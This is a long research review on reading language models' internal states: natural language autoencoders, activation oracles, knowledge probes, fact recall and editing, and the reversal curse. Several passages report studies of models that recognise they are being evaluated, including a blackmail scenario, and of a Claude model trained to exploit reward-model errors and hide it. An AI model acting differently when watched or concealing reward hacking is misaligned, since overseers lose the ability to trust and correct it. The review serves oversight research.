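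Anthropic's announcement of the method, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), reports signs of such evaluation awareness on 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. The figure was 16% on a test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while coding, although Claude never said during that test that it suspected it was being tested. On real conversations from claude.ai, the figure was under 1%.

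For these figures, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from Claude's replies in each transcript, generated an explanation for each token, and counted the transcript as aware if a grading model flagged any of the explanations. If each explanation had an independent 0.5% chance of a false flag, this rule would count 22% of transcripts as aware by accident. The low rate on real conversations shows that false flags are much rarer than that in ordinary chat, but coding problems might produce more of them. The closest comparison is with Anthropic's internal coding sessions, where the rule counted 2 of 50 as aware, both of them conversations about designing evaluations.

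The researchers could not check the explanations against what Claude really took to be the case, so they tested whether the measure moved as it should in three comparisons:

- It was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and Claude voiced no suspicion at all on 7 of those 10.
- Steering Claude towards a state linked to being in a test raised the measure on all six evaluations they tried, and steering away lowered it.
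- Rewriting the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more like real requests lowered the measure or left it unchanged, although several of the differences were within the noise.

The steering result is the least informative about what Claude represents in an ordinary test. The researchers built the steering vector from a prompt that said a test was under way, then added it at every layer, including the one the verbaliser reads. The result is a useful check that the verbaliser can report such information when it is present. The other two comparisons use unmodified activations, but they don't identify the proposition. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that a state encoding artificial prompts or the format of a benchmark would change in the same way. A model can recognise a familiar format without believing that someone is running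 a test, yet one of the explanations that counted as aware read "Consistent with swebench task format".

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also warn against reading the percentages as credences. A rate of 20% doesn't mean that Claude assigns a probability of 0.2 to being in a test. In the blackmail scenario, the measured rate was lower than the rate at which Claude openly voiced suspicion, partly because the measure sampled only 50 tokens of a long reply. The evidence supports the comparative conclusion that Claude's activations carry more information associated with tests in some situations than in others, often with no sign of it in the text. That alone is a reason for developers to make their tests more realistic.

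### What a good reconstruction leaves unchecked

The verbalisers also make false claims about the text. For the rhyme about a rabbit, one explanation quoted the words "Wearing my white jacket", which are not in the text. For a passage on Korean historical records, another named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims about the input stayed roughly flat during training, even as reconstruction improved. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about specific details, and claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more reliable than those that appeared once. These findings cover only claims that one can check against the text, and nobody has a comparable error rate for claims about what the model is planning or suspects.

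Šekrst and Geld argue that reconstruction is the wrong kind of test for such claims, because a text can identify an activation without correctly describing what it does. They imagine an explanation that says a state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that this state is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first half may be enough to reconstruct the activation. If so, replacing the second half with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, might not lower the score much.

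Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves more generally that no reconstruction score can guarantee that a verbaliser's words mean what a reader takes them to mean. If the verbaliser consistently swapped "rewarded" and "penalised", and the reconstructor swapped them back, every reconstruction would be exactly as good as before, but the explanations would mislead anyone who read them.

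The steering experiment with rewards offers some protection against this error. If the explanation had swapped the two words, editing it would have pushed Claude's choices in the opposite direction from the one the researchers expected. But a successful edit doesn't show which attitude the model has towards the proposition. Šekrst and Geld observe that the altered state could be a belief about rewards, a representation of the instructions, or a disposition towards a certain output, and that all three could respond to steering in the same way.

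Denamganaï also measured how much a reader can learn from explanations of two smaller models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B, using true accounts of about 95 conversations per model and false versions that changed one or two details. Results are given as gains, the share of the distance from a baseline to a perfect score, so a score of 60% against a baseline of 50% is a gain of 20%. For Qwen, automated readers had gains of 58–74% at telling which conversation an account described. At telling the true account from the false ones, a language model that read the explanations gained only 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma. It gained 92–100% when it read the conversation itself. Answers from an activation oracle were little better than the explanations.

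An auditor who has the conversation doesn't need a verbaliser to learn what it contains, so Denamganaï also asked whether a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer, which the conversation alone could not settle. Rerunning the model without the hint showed whether it had. A linear probe could find this information in the activations, but the verbaliser's explanations never mentioned the hint. These results come from small models, and the explanations for Claude may be better. But the results show that a verbaliser can omit the fact an auditor needs from it, even when the activation contains that fact.

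### Reading the activation or adding to it?

A verbaliser is a complete language model with its own knowledge, so it can draw conclusions that the examined model never drew. If Claude's activation in the blackmail scenario encodes only an office email, an affair and a planned shutdown, a verbaliser that began as a copy of Claude might still infer that the scene was a safety test. The explanation would then report the verbaliser's own inference. More realistic prompts would also make the verbaliser less likely to infer a test, so the comparisons described above can't rule this out. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think the risk is smaller than when asking Claude a follow-up question, because the verbaliser receives a single activation and not the whole conversation.

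Questions can make the problem worse. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) argues that verbalisers trained to answer questions mix information from the activation with information they already have. If a researcher asks whether the model represents the user as Russian, the question suggests an answer. The evidence is stronger if an autoencoder's output mentions Russian without such a question.

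Anthropic's test of hidden motives shows how hard it can be to separate the two sources. Researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed errors in the models that score chatbots' answers during training. The model then learned to exploit these errors and hide that it was doing so. An automated auditor with an autoencoder found this motive 12–15% of the time without access to the training data, compared with under 3% for an auditor with other tools. Some explanations named the Oxford study. But the verbaliser had started as a copy of the trained model, so its weights also held information about the study.

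Some evidence suggests that the activation also mattered. Autoencoders trained at a later layer did not produce terms about scoring models, although their outputs often mentioned particular errors. If the terms had come entirely from the verbaliser's own weights, the choice of layer should have made less difference.

Other experiments avoid this difficulty. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied verbalisers to models that learned to conceal a secret word only after the verbalisers had been trained. Three models with different secret words processed the same text, so neither the text nor the verbaliser's weights could have indicated which word a given model was concealing. The explanations named each model's own word at 12–25% of positions.

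*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) combined the activations for three words of an analogy into a single vector, such as Paris minus France plus Norway, which should give Oslo. At the most informative position, the explanations named the fourth word 80–87% of the time, and they named it even more often when they didn't mention the relevant input words. Verbalisers can therefore read real information from a vector, but it remains unclear how much of a particular sentence about a model's suspicions or plans comes from the vector and how much from inference.

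### Confidence and blind spots

An auditor would want to know when a verbaliser is guessing. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) tested four oracles on secret words and found that they were right on 17–65% of samples. Asking an oracle to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 gave no useful signal. One oracle gave 100 to both a correct answer and a wrong one. It worked much better to ask the same question 20 times and use the frequency of the most common answer as the confidence score, which was 75% for that correct answer and 10% for the wrong one.

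The best method was to supply the 20 candidate words and compare the probabilities the oracle gave them. This also raised accuracy, because vague words like "secret" no longer competed with the real answer. But it requires the auditor to list the possible facts in advance, which is the restriction that verbalisers were meant to remove. Torrielli and colleagues also cite a study of safety tasks in which about half of the oracles' free-form answers were too generic to check.

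What a verbaliser leaves out is no more reliable as evidence than what it reports. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (Bersia and Gaintseva, 2026) found that oracles did worse when their training used activations from the model being investigated. In tests on models that gave hints about a secret word, an oracle trained on the original model named the word 94% of the time. The rate fell to 71% for oracles trained on a model with a different secret, and to 35% for those trained on a model with the same secret.

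Linear probes could still detect the word inside the oracles that failed to name it, so the information had reached them but was missing from their answers. One plausible reason is that the word left a trace in every training example but was never part of the right answer, which would teach an oracle to ignore it. A real hidden motive might leave a similarly constant trace. Auditors can look for such failures by comparing several verbalisers with different training, and by planting a known secret in a copy of the model and checking whether each verbaliser reports it.

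## Do models know more than they say?

The oracles that failed to name a secret word still carried it in their activations. Ordinary chatbots may do something similar with facts. For example, a chatbot might name the wrong author of a book although its activations favour the right one. If this is common, developers could reduce errors without teaching models anything new. To find out how common it is, researchers need a measure of knowledge that applies to both outputs and activations.

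### Scoring knowledge by ranking answers

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, proposed such a measure. It requires a question, some correct answers, some plausible incorrect ones, and a method that gives each answer a score. The model's knowledge of the question is the share of correct–incorrect pairs in which the correct answer scores higher:

K = pairs ranked the right way / all correct–incorrect pairs

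K is the AUROC of a scoring method's scores for the answers to a single question. A scoring method is external if it uses only the model's output probabilities, and internal if it can also use activations. A model has hidden knowledge if an internal method gives a higher average K than every external method, by a statistically significant margin.

Suppose a model has to say which country Oslo is in, and we score two correct answers and three incorrect ones.

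| Answer | Correct? | Output probability | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | No | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Norway | Yes | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Denmark | No | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| The Kingdom of Norway | Yes | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Finland | No | 0.01 | 0.20 |

There are six pairs. By output probability, "Norway" ranks above Denmark and Finland, and "The Kingdom of Norway" ranks above only Finland, so K is 3/6, or 0.5. By probe score, "Norway" ranks above all three incorrect answers and "The Kingdom of Norway" ranks above two, so K is 5/6, or about 0.83. The relative gap is 0.33/0.5, or 67%. Neither method shows perfect knowledge, which requires K = 1.

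Gekhman and colleagues applied this to three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and about 1,700 questions on spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels. For each question they sampled 1,000 answers, used another language model to grade them, and added the right answer if no sample contained it. They tried three external scores: the probability of the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability of "True" when they asked the model whether the answer was correct. The internal score came from a linear probe on the activations for the question and answer together.

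The probe's K was on average 40% higher than the best external score's. The gap was 57% for Gemma, 48% for Mistral and 14% for Llama. In a smaller test on Qwen3-32B, it was 12.5%. The "True" score was the best external score in every setting, and it accounts for Llama's small gap. Models can often recognise a right answer that they are unlikely to produce. The result depends on which external scores the researchers try, because the definition requires the probe to beat every possible one and the study tested three.

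### Answers that never come up

Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers to each question, and for 56% of the questions every answer was wrong. In 9% of questions, the model never produced the right answer, but the probe ranked it above every wrong one. That share fell to 7.2% when they counted only cases where the model also gave the right answer a probability below 1%.

One of their questions was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine also called the B58, and Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" about 0.01. Gemma never produced "Volvo Buses", the answer in the dataset. K was 3/8 by output probability, 5/8 by the "True" score and 1 by the probe. Like AUROC, K depends only on how the answers are ranked, so it can be 1 even when the scores of correct answers are low. The probe gave "Volvo Buses" only 0.465 and "Volvo" 0.08, so with a cut-off of 0.5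 it would have rejected every answer on the list.

The probe probably learned more than how likely the model was to give an answer. Each correct training example was the model's own first choice, while the incorrect ones came from random sampling, so a probe that had learned only that likelihood would have ranked a never-sampled answer low. It is harder to rule out that the probe learned what the dataset's answers look like. The correct training examples all matched the dataset's answers exactly, and the answers that the researchers added came from the same dataset. The researchers kept the people and things in the training questions out of the test, which stops the probe from learning the facts themselves but not the wording of the answers.

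Using the probe to choose answers improved accuracy modestly. The sample it scored highest out of 1,000 was correct 23.7% of the time, compared with 22.3% for the most probable sample and 21.2% for the model's ordinary answer. Accuracy with the probe would have been 32.0% if the candidates had always included the right answer.

### Signals in the answer itself

A year earlier, Orgad, Toker and colleagues had looked for signs of correctness in answers that models wrote freely (*LLMs Know More Than They Show*, 2024). They found the strongest signal at the exact answer tokens, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. On trivia questions, a probe on Mistral-7B had an AUROC of 0.71 at the last token of the reply and 0.85 at the exact answer. They also found a fairly strong signal at the end of the question, before the model had written anything. That signal can't depend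 on which answer the model goes on to give, so it probably reflects whether the model can answer the question.

They then sampled 30 answers to each question and used the probe to choose one. This helped most on questions where the model did not tend to give the right answer. For some types of these questions, such as those the model usually got wrong but occasionally got right, accuracy rose by 30–40 percentage points. However, a probe trained on one dataset rarely beat the output scores on another, except when the two datasets required similar skills.

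Choosing among answers to the same question is a different task from predicting which questions a model will get wrong. A probe could predict errors well by detecting that a question is about an obscure person, without any information about which answer is right. Gekhman and colleagues therefore compute K separately for each question. Much of the evidence against hidden knowledge comes from predicting errors, so it doesn't directly contradict their evidence for it.

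### Stronger baselines, smaller gaps

Researchers can score a model's output on a multiple-choice question in at least two ways. In cloze scoring, they measure the probability of each option's words as a continuation of the question. This penalises long or unusual wording, and the options never appear together in the prompt. In lettered scoring, they list all the options with letters in the prompt and compare the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D".

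In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) used 50 labelled examples to estimate a direction in activation space that separates correct from incorrect answers. Their main baseline was cloze scoring. On one set of factual questions, the direction picked the right answer 66.5% of the time for Gemma-2-2B, compared with 44.4% for cloze scoring. Across five models, it beat cloze scoring by up to 32 percentage points on factual questions and by 38–52 points on TruthfulQA, a test about popular misconceptions. Beating cloze scoring doesn't by itself show that the activations hold something the outputs lack, because lettered scoring might close much of the gap.

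A real gap between what a model knows and what it says is more plausible on TruthfulQA, because the most probable answer may be a mistake that many people repeat. But the correct answers may also share a cautious style, and a direction in the model's activations fitted to examples from the test could pick up that style.

A model's actual answers can be an even weaker baseline. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked a model with 0.6 billion parameters whether conclusions followed from premises. It answered "yes" all 1,200 times, although half the conclusions were invalid. A probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96, but the model's score for "yes" minus its score for "no" did nearly as well, with an AUROC of 0.89.

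Suppose this difference is 5 and 4 for two valid conclusions, and 3 and 2 for two invalid ones. The model answers "yes" to all four because the numbers are all positive, but a cut-off of 3.5 instead of 0 would make all four answers correct. Villuri and colleagues raised the small model's accuracy from 50% to 81% just by moving the cut-off. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the probe outperformed the score difference by only 0.008.

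A misplaced cut-off can't explain the gap that Gekhman and colleagues found, because adding the same amount to every score leaves K unchanged. Villuri and colleagues also found a case where the probe still did clearly better than the output. They described an ant's moves on a grid and asked the model whether the ant ended at a given position, choosing wrong positions that couldn't be identified as wrong from the positions alone. On short routes, the probe scored 0.70 and the output 0.59. On long routes, which the model apparently couldn't follow, both were close to chance.

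*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2026) has the most thorough baseline. It trains a classifier to spot errors from everything available without activations: the question, the answer's wording and format, its probability, and the model's consistency across samples. It then adds the activations. The language model's two tasks were to recall the official codes for cyberattack techniques and software weaknesses, where an error meant giving a code that doesn't exist, and to answer multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity.

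| Test | Probe alone | Weaker baseline | Stronger baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia, Mistral-7B (Orgad and colleagues) | 0.85 | 0.60, average token score | 0.75, lowest score among the answer tokens |
| Logic, 0.6B model (Villuri and colleagues) | 0.96 | 0.50, the model's answers | 0.89, "yes" score minus "no" score |
| Multiple choice, Llama-3.1-8B (Li and colleagues) | 0.79 | 0.75, all information but only the chosen option's text | 0.77, with the full reply as well |
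| Codes, Qwen2.5-7B (Li and colleagues) | 0.94 | 0.98, the code alone | 0.99, all information |

The probe for codes does worse than a classifier given only the code the model produced, although the probe looks excellent by itself. The same codes could appear in training and test, so the classifier could learn which ones were fake. Adding activations to the full baseline improved AUROC by 0.002 for Qwen and 0.004 for Llama. The gains on multiple choice were larger, at 0.028 for Qwen and 0.039 for Llama, with the full reply in the baseline.

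These gains look very different partly because a baseline of 0.99 leaves little room for improvement. Each gain closes between 14% and 17% of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score. Activations therefore seem to add some information about errors in both tasks, but much less than the probes' scores alone suggest.

Simple features of the text can also account for a probe's success. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), a probe picked a correct answer out of four for 34 of 39 questions, compared with 23 expected by chance. A selector using only features such as length and whether the answer was cut off succeeded for 35, mainly because most groups of four included an unreadable answer that was easy to avoid. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that activations improved predictions of correctness by at most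 about 3 percentage points over features of the prompt. The paper's suggested explanation is that a model must represent whether it is about to refuse, because that is its own decision, but need not represent whether its answer is true.

### Could another model predict the errors as well?

If a probe predicts a model's errors only because some questions are hard for models in general, a probe on another model's activations should predict them just as well. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues (2026) tested this with three models and five datasets. They trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either that model's activations at the end of the question or another model's. They say a model has "privileged knowledge" of its correctness if its own activations work better. On the full datasets, they found no consistent advantage for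 a model's own activations.

However, the models tended to succeed and fail on the same questions. Any two of them were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones. Suppose models A and B are both right or both wrong on 80 questions out of 100. A probe that perfectly predicts whether B will be right is then also correct about A on those 80 questions, without any information specific to A, and wrong about A on the other 20.

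Ashuach and colleagues therefore looked separately at the questions on which the two models differed, without retraining the probes. For factual questions, a model's own activations now gave better predictions in all nine combinations of model and dataset, by about 5%. For mathematics they gave no advantage. The percentage is the share of the remaining distance to a perfect score:

gap = (own − other) / (1 − other)

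An AUROC of 0.525 from the model's own activations and 0.50 from the other model's is a relative gap of 5%, so the raw differences were small, typically around 0.02–0.03. The advantage of using the model's own activations appeared only from the early-to-middle layers onward, which fits the idea that it comes from retrieving stored facts. Whether a model can solve a mathematical problem seems to depend more on the problem itself, which any model can read.

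The size of this gap is hard to interpret. On these questions, any information the other model's activations carry about its own success is misleading about the first model's success, so part of the gap may come from the other probe being misled. But this could happen only if activations carry some information specific to each model, so the qualitative conclusion still holds. Privileged knowledge is also not necessarily hidden knowledge. Ashuach and colleagues compared models with one another and not with their own output probabilities, which might contain the same information.

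Much of what these probes detect seems to be the model's familiarity with a question's subject. When Ashuach and colleagues reduced factual questions to their names and nouns, probes kept 54–75% of their advantage over chance.

### Recall or truth?

A probe can miss a model's mistake when it concerns something the model has often read about. In an example from *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a model could use the strong link between Barack Obama and Chicago to say correctly that he studied there or wrongly that he was born there. Both answers come from recall, whereas the same model is probably guessing if it says that the little-known Brenda Johnston was born in Portland.

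Cheang and colleagues separated the two kinds of error by blocking attention to the subject's name. They counted an error as driven by association if blocking changed the model's output probabilities more than it did for correct answers on average. In Llama-3-8B, a probe at the last token distinguished correct answers from association-driven errors with an AUROC of only 0.69, compared with 0.93 for the other errors. They conclude that activations mainly reflect whether a model is recalling stored knowledge, not whether its output is true.

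The 0.69 is still higher than the score for the answer's probability, which was 0.49 on the same errors, no better than chance. The activations therefore carried information about truth that this simple baseline missed, but too little for a reliable detector. These errors were also much more common for well-known subjects, making up 14% of answers about the most popular subjects and 1% of answers about the least popular.

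In the Volvo question, "BMW" looks like an error of this kind, since B58 is strongly associated with BMW. A probe that measured only the strength of recall should have ranked "BMW" high, but this one ranked it second from last. The researchers chose this single example for illustration. A more informative test would compute K separately for questions where association drives the model's top wrong answer.

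### Three explanations for a gap

Decoding, the step that turns probabilities into text, could cause a gap between what a probe finds and what a model answers. A model that starts with the wrong token may be unable to recover the right answer. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models only the first token of the correct answer and let them continue. This corrected between a fifth and a half of their errors on answers of two or more tokens. A random first token lowered accuracy, so the improvement didn't come merely from being given a first token.

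The first token also reveals part of the answer. Sok and colleagues therefore compared correct starts with incorrect ones that fit the same type of answer and had equal probability under the model. The models continued the correct starts more confidently. Supplying the correct first token fixed about two-thirds of errors when that token had been the model's second to fifth choice, but under a third when it had ranked below the top thousand. Decoding therefore explains near misses better than it explains answers that never appear in 1,000 samples.

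If decoding is the cause, researchers should be able to recover the knowledge without looking inside the model, by asking it to check candidate answers or letting it reason before it replies. Reasoning helps, but Calderon and colleagues found that frontier models still failed to recall 11–12% of facts when they reasoned first. A model also doesn't always use the facts it can recall. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), a Claude model had to choose between two scientists. In 61% of its errors, it had correctly answered separate questions about both relevant facts.

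The second possible cause is suppression, in which training lowers the probability of an answer that can still be identified as right from the activations. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that post-training may concentrate probability on one answer, or favour fluent answers over accurate ones. To test this, researchers could compare a model before and after post-training. If suppression is the cause, K should stay the same for the probe but fall for every external score. New prompts and cut-offs should fail to recover the answer, but changing the activations should recover it, even for facts that weren't used to choose the change.

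Finally, the probe may have learned the task from its labelled examples. Gekhman and colleagues trained their probe on 2,000 questions per model, but the output scores they compared it with used no labelled examples. A fairer comparison trains a classifier of output features on the same examples, as Li and colleagues did. Researchers can also train the probe on another model's activations, or test it on a kind of fact that was not in its training data. If the other model's activations work just as well, or the probe fails on new kinds of fact, its original success is weak evidence of what this particular model knows.

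*Revealing economic facts* (2025) provides some evidence against this third explanation. Linear models trained on language models' activations estimated economic statistics more accurately than the language models' written answers did, even for statistics for which the linear models had no labelled data. But written answers are a weak baseline, and the language models' output probabilities might have contained the same information.

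## Which stored facts can a model retrieve and reason with?

A model may answer one question about a fact correctly but fail another about the same fact. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) report that GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but couldn't name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. Its weights must have stored some link between the two names, yet the model retrieved it for only one of the questions. Tracing what a model does between reading a name and producing a fact about it helps explain how this can happen.

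### How a model recalls a fact

Much of what researchers know about recall comes from older and smaller models. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) studied GPT-2 XL with the noise-and-restore method described earlier for the Space Needle. Across 1,000 factual statements, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single vector, at the last token of the name in layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring the output of feed-forward layers at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with only 1.6 for attention.

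Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, worked out the order of events in prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", which GPT-2 and GPT-J complete with "Apple". They describe three steps:

1. Early feed-forward layers add information about the subject at the last token of its name. At "Iron Man", for example, the activations pointed to words such as "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark".
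2. Attention carries information about the relation ("is owned by") to the last token of the prompt.
3. Attention in later layers uses the relation to pick the wanted attribute out of everything at the subject's name.

To test the first step, Geva and colleagues switched off ten consecutive layers' contributions to the subject's last token. Switching off early feed-forward layers cut the share of subject-related words by about 88%, while switching off attention cut it by less than 30%. They then stopped the prompt's last token from attending to the subject in middle and upper layers, which lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words lowered it by 35–45%, mostly in earlier layers. In 68% of GPT-2's answers, the final answer was already the top-ranked word in the output of at least one attention layer. That word had ranked about 1,000th on average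 at the subject's token, so attention had selected it from many candidates.

These experiments used only questions the models answered correctly, and reading intermediate activations as words is an approximation. If the account is right, recall depends on the name in the prompt. "Tom Cruise" can trigger the first step in recalling facts about Tom Cruise, but when a prompt names only Mary Lee Pfeiffer, recall starts from her name, and the model may have stored much less about her.

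### Finding a fact and changing it

Meng and colleagues tested their account by rewriting facts. They treated one feed-forward weight matrix W as a memory that turns a key k, the pattern of activity at a subject's last token, into a value v. To move the Space Needle to Paris, they searched for a value v* that made the model answer "Paris", and then replaced W with

W′ = W + (v* − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

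C summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text. Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v*, and including C keeps changes to the outputs for other keys small. On a standard test, the edited model gave the intended answer 99.8% of the time.

A successful edit to a layer does not show that the fact was stored there. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) compared tracing results with edit success for 652 facts that GPT-J could recall. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, edits to a layer should work best for the facts that tracing places there. At layer 6, the usual choice, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13), and in most layers it was near zero. The choice of layer accounted for 94.7% of the variation in how well an edit worked, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

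One possible reason is that every layer adds to the same residual stream, so a strong enough addition at one layer can outweigh what another layer adds. A successful edit therefore shows where someone can override a fact, which may not be where the model stored it. It also doesn't show whether the model believes the new fact.

### The reversal curse

GPT-4's training data is secret, so the Tom Cruise example can't show what caused the failure. Berglund and colleagues therefore invented celebrities and trained models on sentences about them, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". The name always came before the description in one group of facts and after it in another. Each group had 30 facts, and each fact had 30 paraphrases that kept the name and description in the same order.

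| Order in training | GPT-3, same order | GPT-3, reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

When the question reversed the order, the model gave the right name no higher probability than a random one, unlike in the near misses described earlier, where the right answer still ranked near the top. A larger dataset didn't help, and neither did adding other facts in both orders. Varied training text helped the models trained on invented biographies, but the paraphrases here all kept the same order.

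GPT-4 named a real celebrity's parent 79% of the time. Given those parents' names, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time, even though one correct answer in ten attempts counted as a success. GPT-4 can infer "B is A" when the prompt contains "A is B", so the failure was in retrieving the fact from its weights.

Later work supports this reading. In controlled experiments reported in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026), models understood inverse relations but still failed on facts they had seen in only one order. Training on both orders made accuracy nearly equal in the two directions. The way a model learns matters too. In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), GLM, which has a different training objective from Llama, reached about 80% on a reversal task where Llama got 0%. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu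 and colleagues, 2024) used each training text twice, once forwards and once backwards with names kept intact, and this greatly improved performance on reversal tasks.

*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) examines whether a model that passes the reversed test stores one fact that it can reach from both ends or two separate facts. The study looked inside models trained by two methods that help them pass. In one, the model predicts hidden words from the text on both sides. In the other, it predicts the next token as usual, but first sees a copy of the passage with some words hidden. The last column shows what happened when training never hid the name that comes first in a fact, so that the model never had to predict it from the rest.

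| Facts | Hidden words | Next token, after a copy with hidden words | Either method, first name never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple artificial relations | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Comparisons between nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

The models' activations for a fact and its reverse were far apart. With the second method, a linear probe couldn't tell whether a step led from a fact to its reverse or to an unrelated fact. Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the models probably stored the fact and its reverse separately, though a linear probe could have missed a more complicated link between them. If they are right, correcting one direction might leave the other wrong, and good answers in both directions are weak evidence that the model stores a single proposition.

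### A remedy that adds no new facts

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* that sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice" can also help, and they prove this for a one-layer transformer. A grid of scores is enough to show a simplified version of the argument. Suppose the model learns that Alice's husband is Bob.

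| | Question names Alice | Question names Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Answer "Alice" | a | x |
| Answer "Bob" | 1 | b |

The training sentence fixes only the score of 1. In this kind of network, gradient descent favours the grid with the smallest nuclear norm, which is the sum of its singular values and tends to be small when the rows are similar. With nothing else to fit, the norm is smallest when a = b = x = 0, so a question about Bob doesn't raise the score of the answer "Alice".

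The identity sentences for Alice and Bob require a = b = 1 as well. The nuclear norm is then

√(3 + x² + 2|1 − x|)

which is about 2.24 at x = 0 and falls to its minimum of 2 at x = 1. The preference for a small norm now raises the score of "Alice" when the question names Bob. The relation in the question, which this grid leaves out, determines whether the answer should be the person or the spouse.

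In a real model with a billion parameters, the remedy raised success on reversed questions from near zero to up to 50%. Ma and colleagues also give "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" as an example of an identity sentence. Such sentences mention the reverse relation, so they may teach the model more than identity.

Today's largest models probably don't fail at reversal as completely as GPT-3 did, since their training data gives many facts in both orders. Difficulty with reversal may still contribute to the failures Calderon and colleagues found in GPT-5 and Gemini-3, because the test required correct answers in both directions.

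### Two steps without writing

To complete "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", a model needs the facts that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin. A model that writes out its steps can write "Texas" first and then answer the simpler question of what the capital of Texas is. Otherwise it has to get from Dallas to Austin while computing the next token.

Finding "Texas" in the activations doesn't show that the model took both steps. According to Geva and colleagues, early layers add many kinds of information about Dallas whatever the question, so "Texas" could be there even if the model had memorised that "Dallas" and "capital" go with "Austin". To test for the two steps, researchers need to change the intermediate fact and see whether the answer changes to match. Anthropic's researchers did this in 2025 with Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they replaced the internal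 features for Texas with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". They also found a more direct route from Dallas to Austin that operated alongside the two-step one.

The recall mechanism suggests why the second step may fail even when a model stores both facts. Suppose a model identifies Texas in layer 20, but the weights that add information about Texas are in layer 10. The activations have already passed layer 10, so the model can't apply those weights to the result. Writing "Texas" solves this problem because the new token goes through every layer, including layer 10.

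A model that can recall each fact may therefore still fail to combine them. The Claude model that compared two scientists wrongly often knew both relevant facts. *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer (2026)* reports a related gap in models that take in images as well as text. Before the model answered, probes could identify the items that belonged in the solution more accurately than they could predict whether the whole answer would be right. Training can narrow such gaps. In 2025, Lin and colleagues used identity sentences, which Ma and colleagues later borrowed, to get models trained only on single steps to combine two.

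### Facts from separate documents

Answering a question can also depend on training documents that share no keywords with it. Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, call the use of such documents out-of-context reasoning. They trained models on descriptions of seven invented chatbots, but not on any conversations with them. One description said that a chatbot called Pangolin answers in German. They then asked the models how Pangolin would reply to an English question.

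A model can retrieve a description as text without being able to follow it. After training on 300 identical copies of each description, GPT-3 acted correctly at most 6% of the time, compared with 2% before this training, a difference the researchers attributed to noise. After training on 300 paraphrases instead, it acted correctly 17% of the time. Even the smallest models learned to repeat the descriptions when asked in new ways, but they improved less at acting on them.

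In a harder version, the prompt mentioned only "Latent's AI assistant". One set of documents said that the company Latent had made Pangolin, and another said that Pangolin answers in German. The best model acted correctly 9% of the time on average, although with one wording of the prompt, GPT-3 answered in German on most of the test questions. The experiments used GPT-3 and Llama-1, and accuracy rose with size in both families, so the results probably understate what current models can do.

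Even an unreliable ability of this kind can affect later training. Berglund and colleagues rewarded a model for writing cheerful film reviews as Pangolin and gave it a much larger reward, which the prompt didn't mention, for writing in German. A model already trained on documents about Pangolin wrote in German 88% of the time after 500 steps of this training. An otherwise similar model that hadn't been trained on the documents never discovered the larger reward. The documents made the first model more likely to reply in German, and training presumably amplified a few early German replies.

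They also give a formal definition of knowledge. A model M knows a proposition p if

M(x) = "Yes" for every input x that means "Is p true?"

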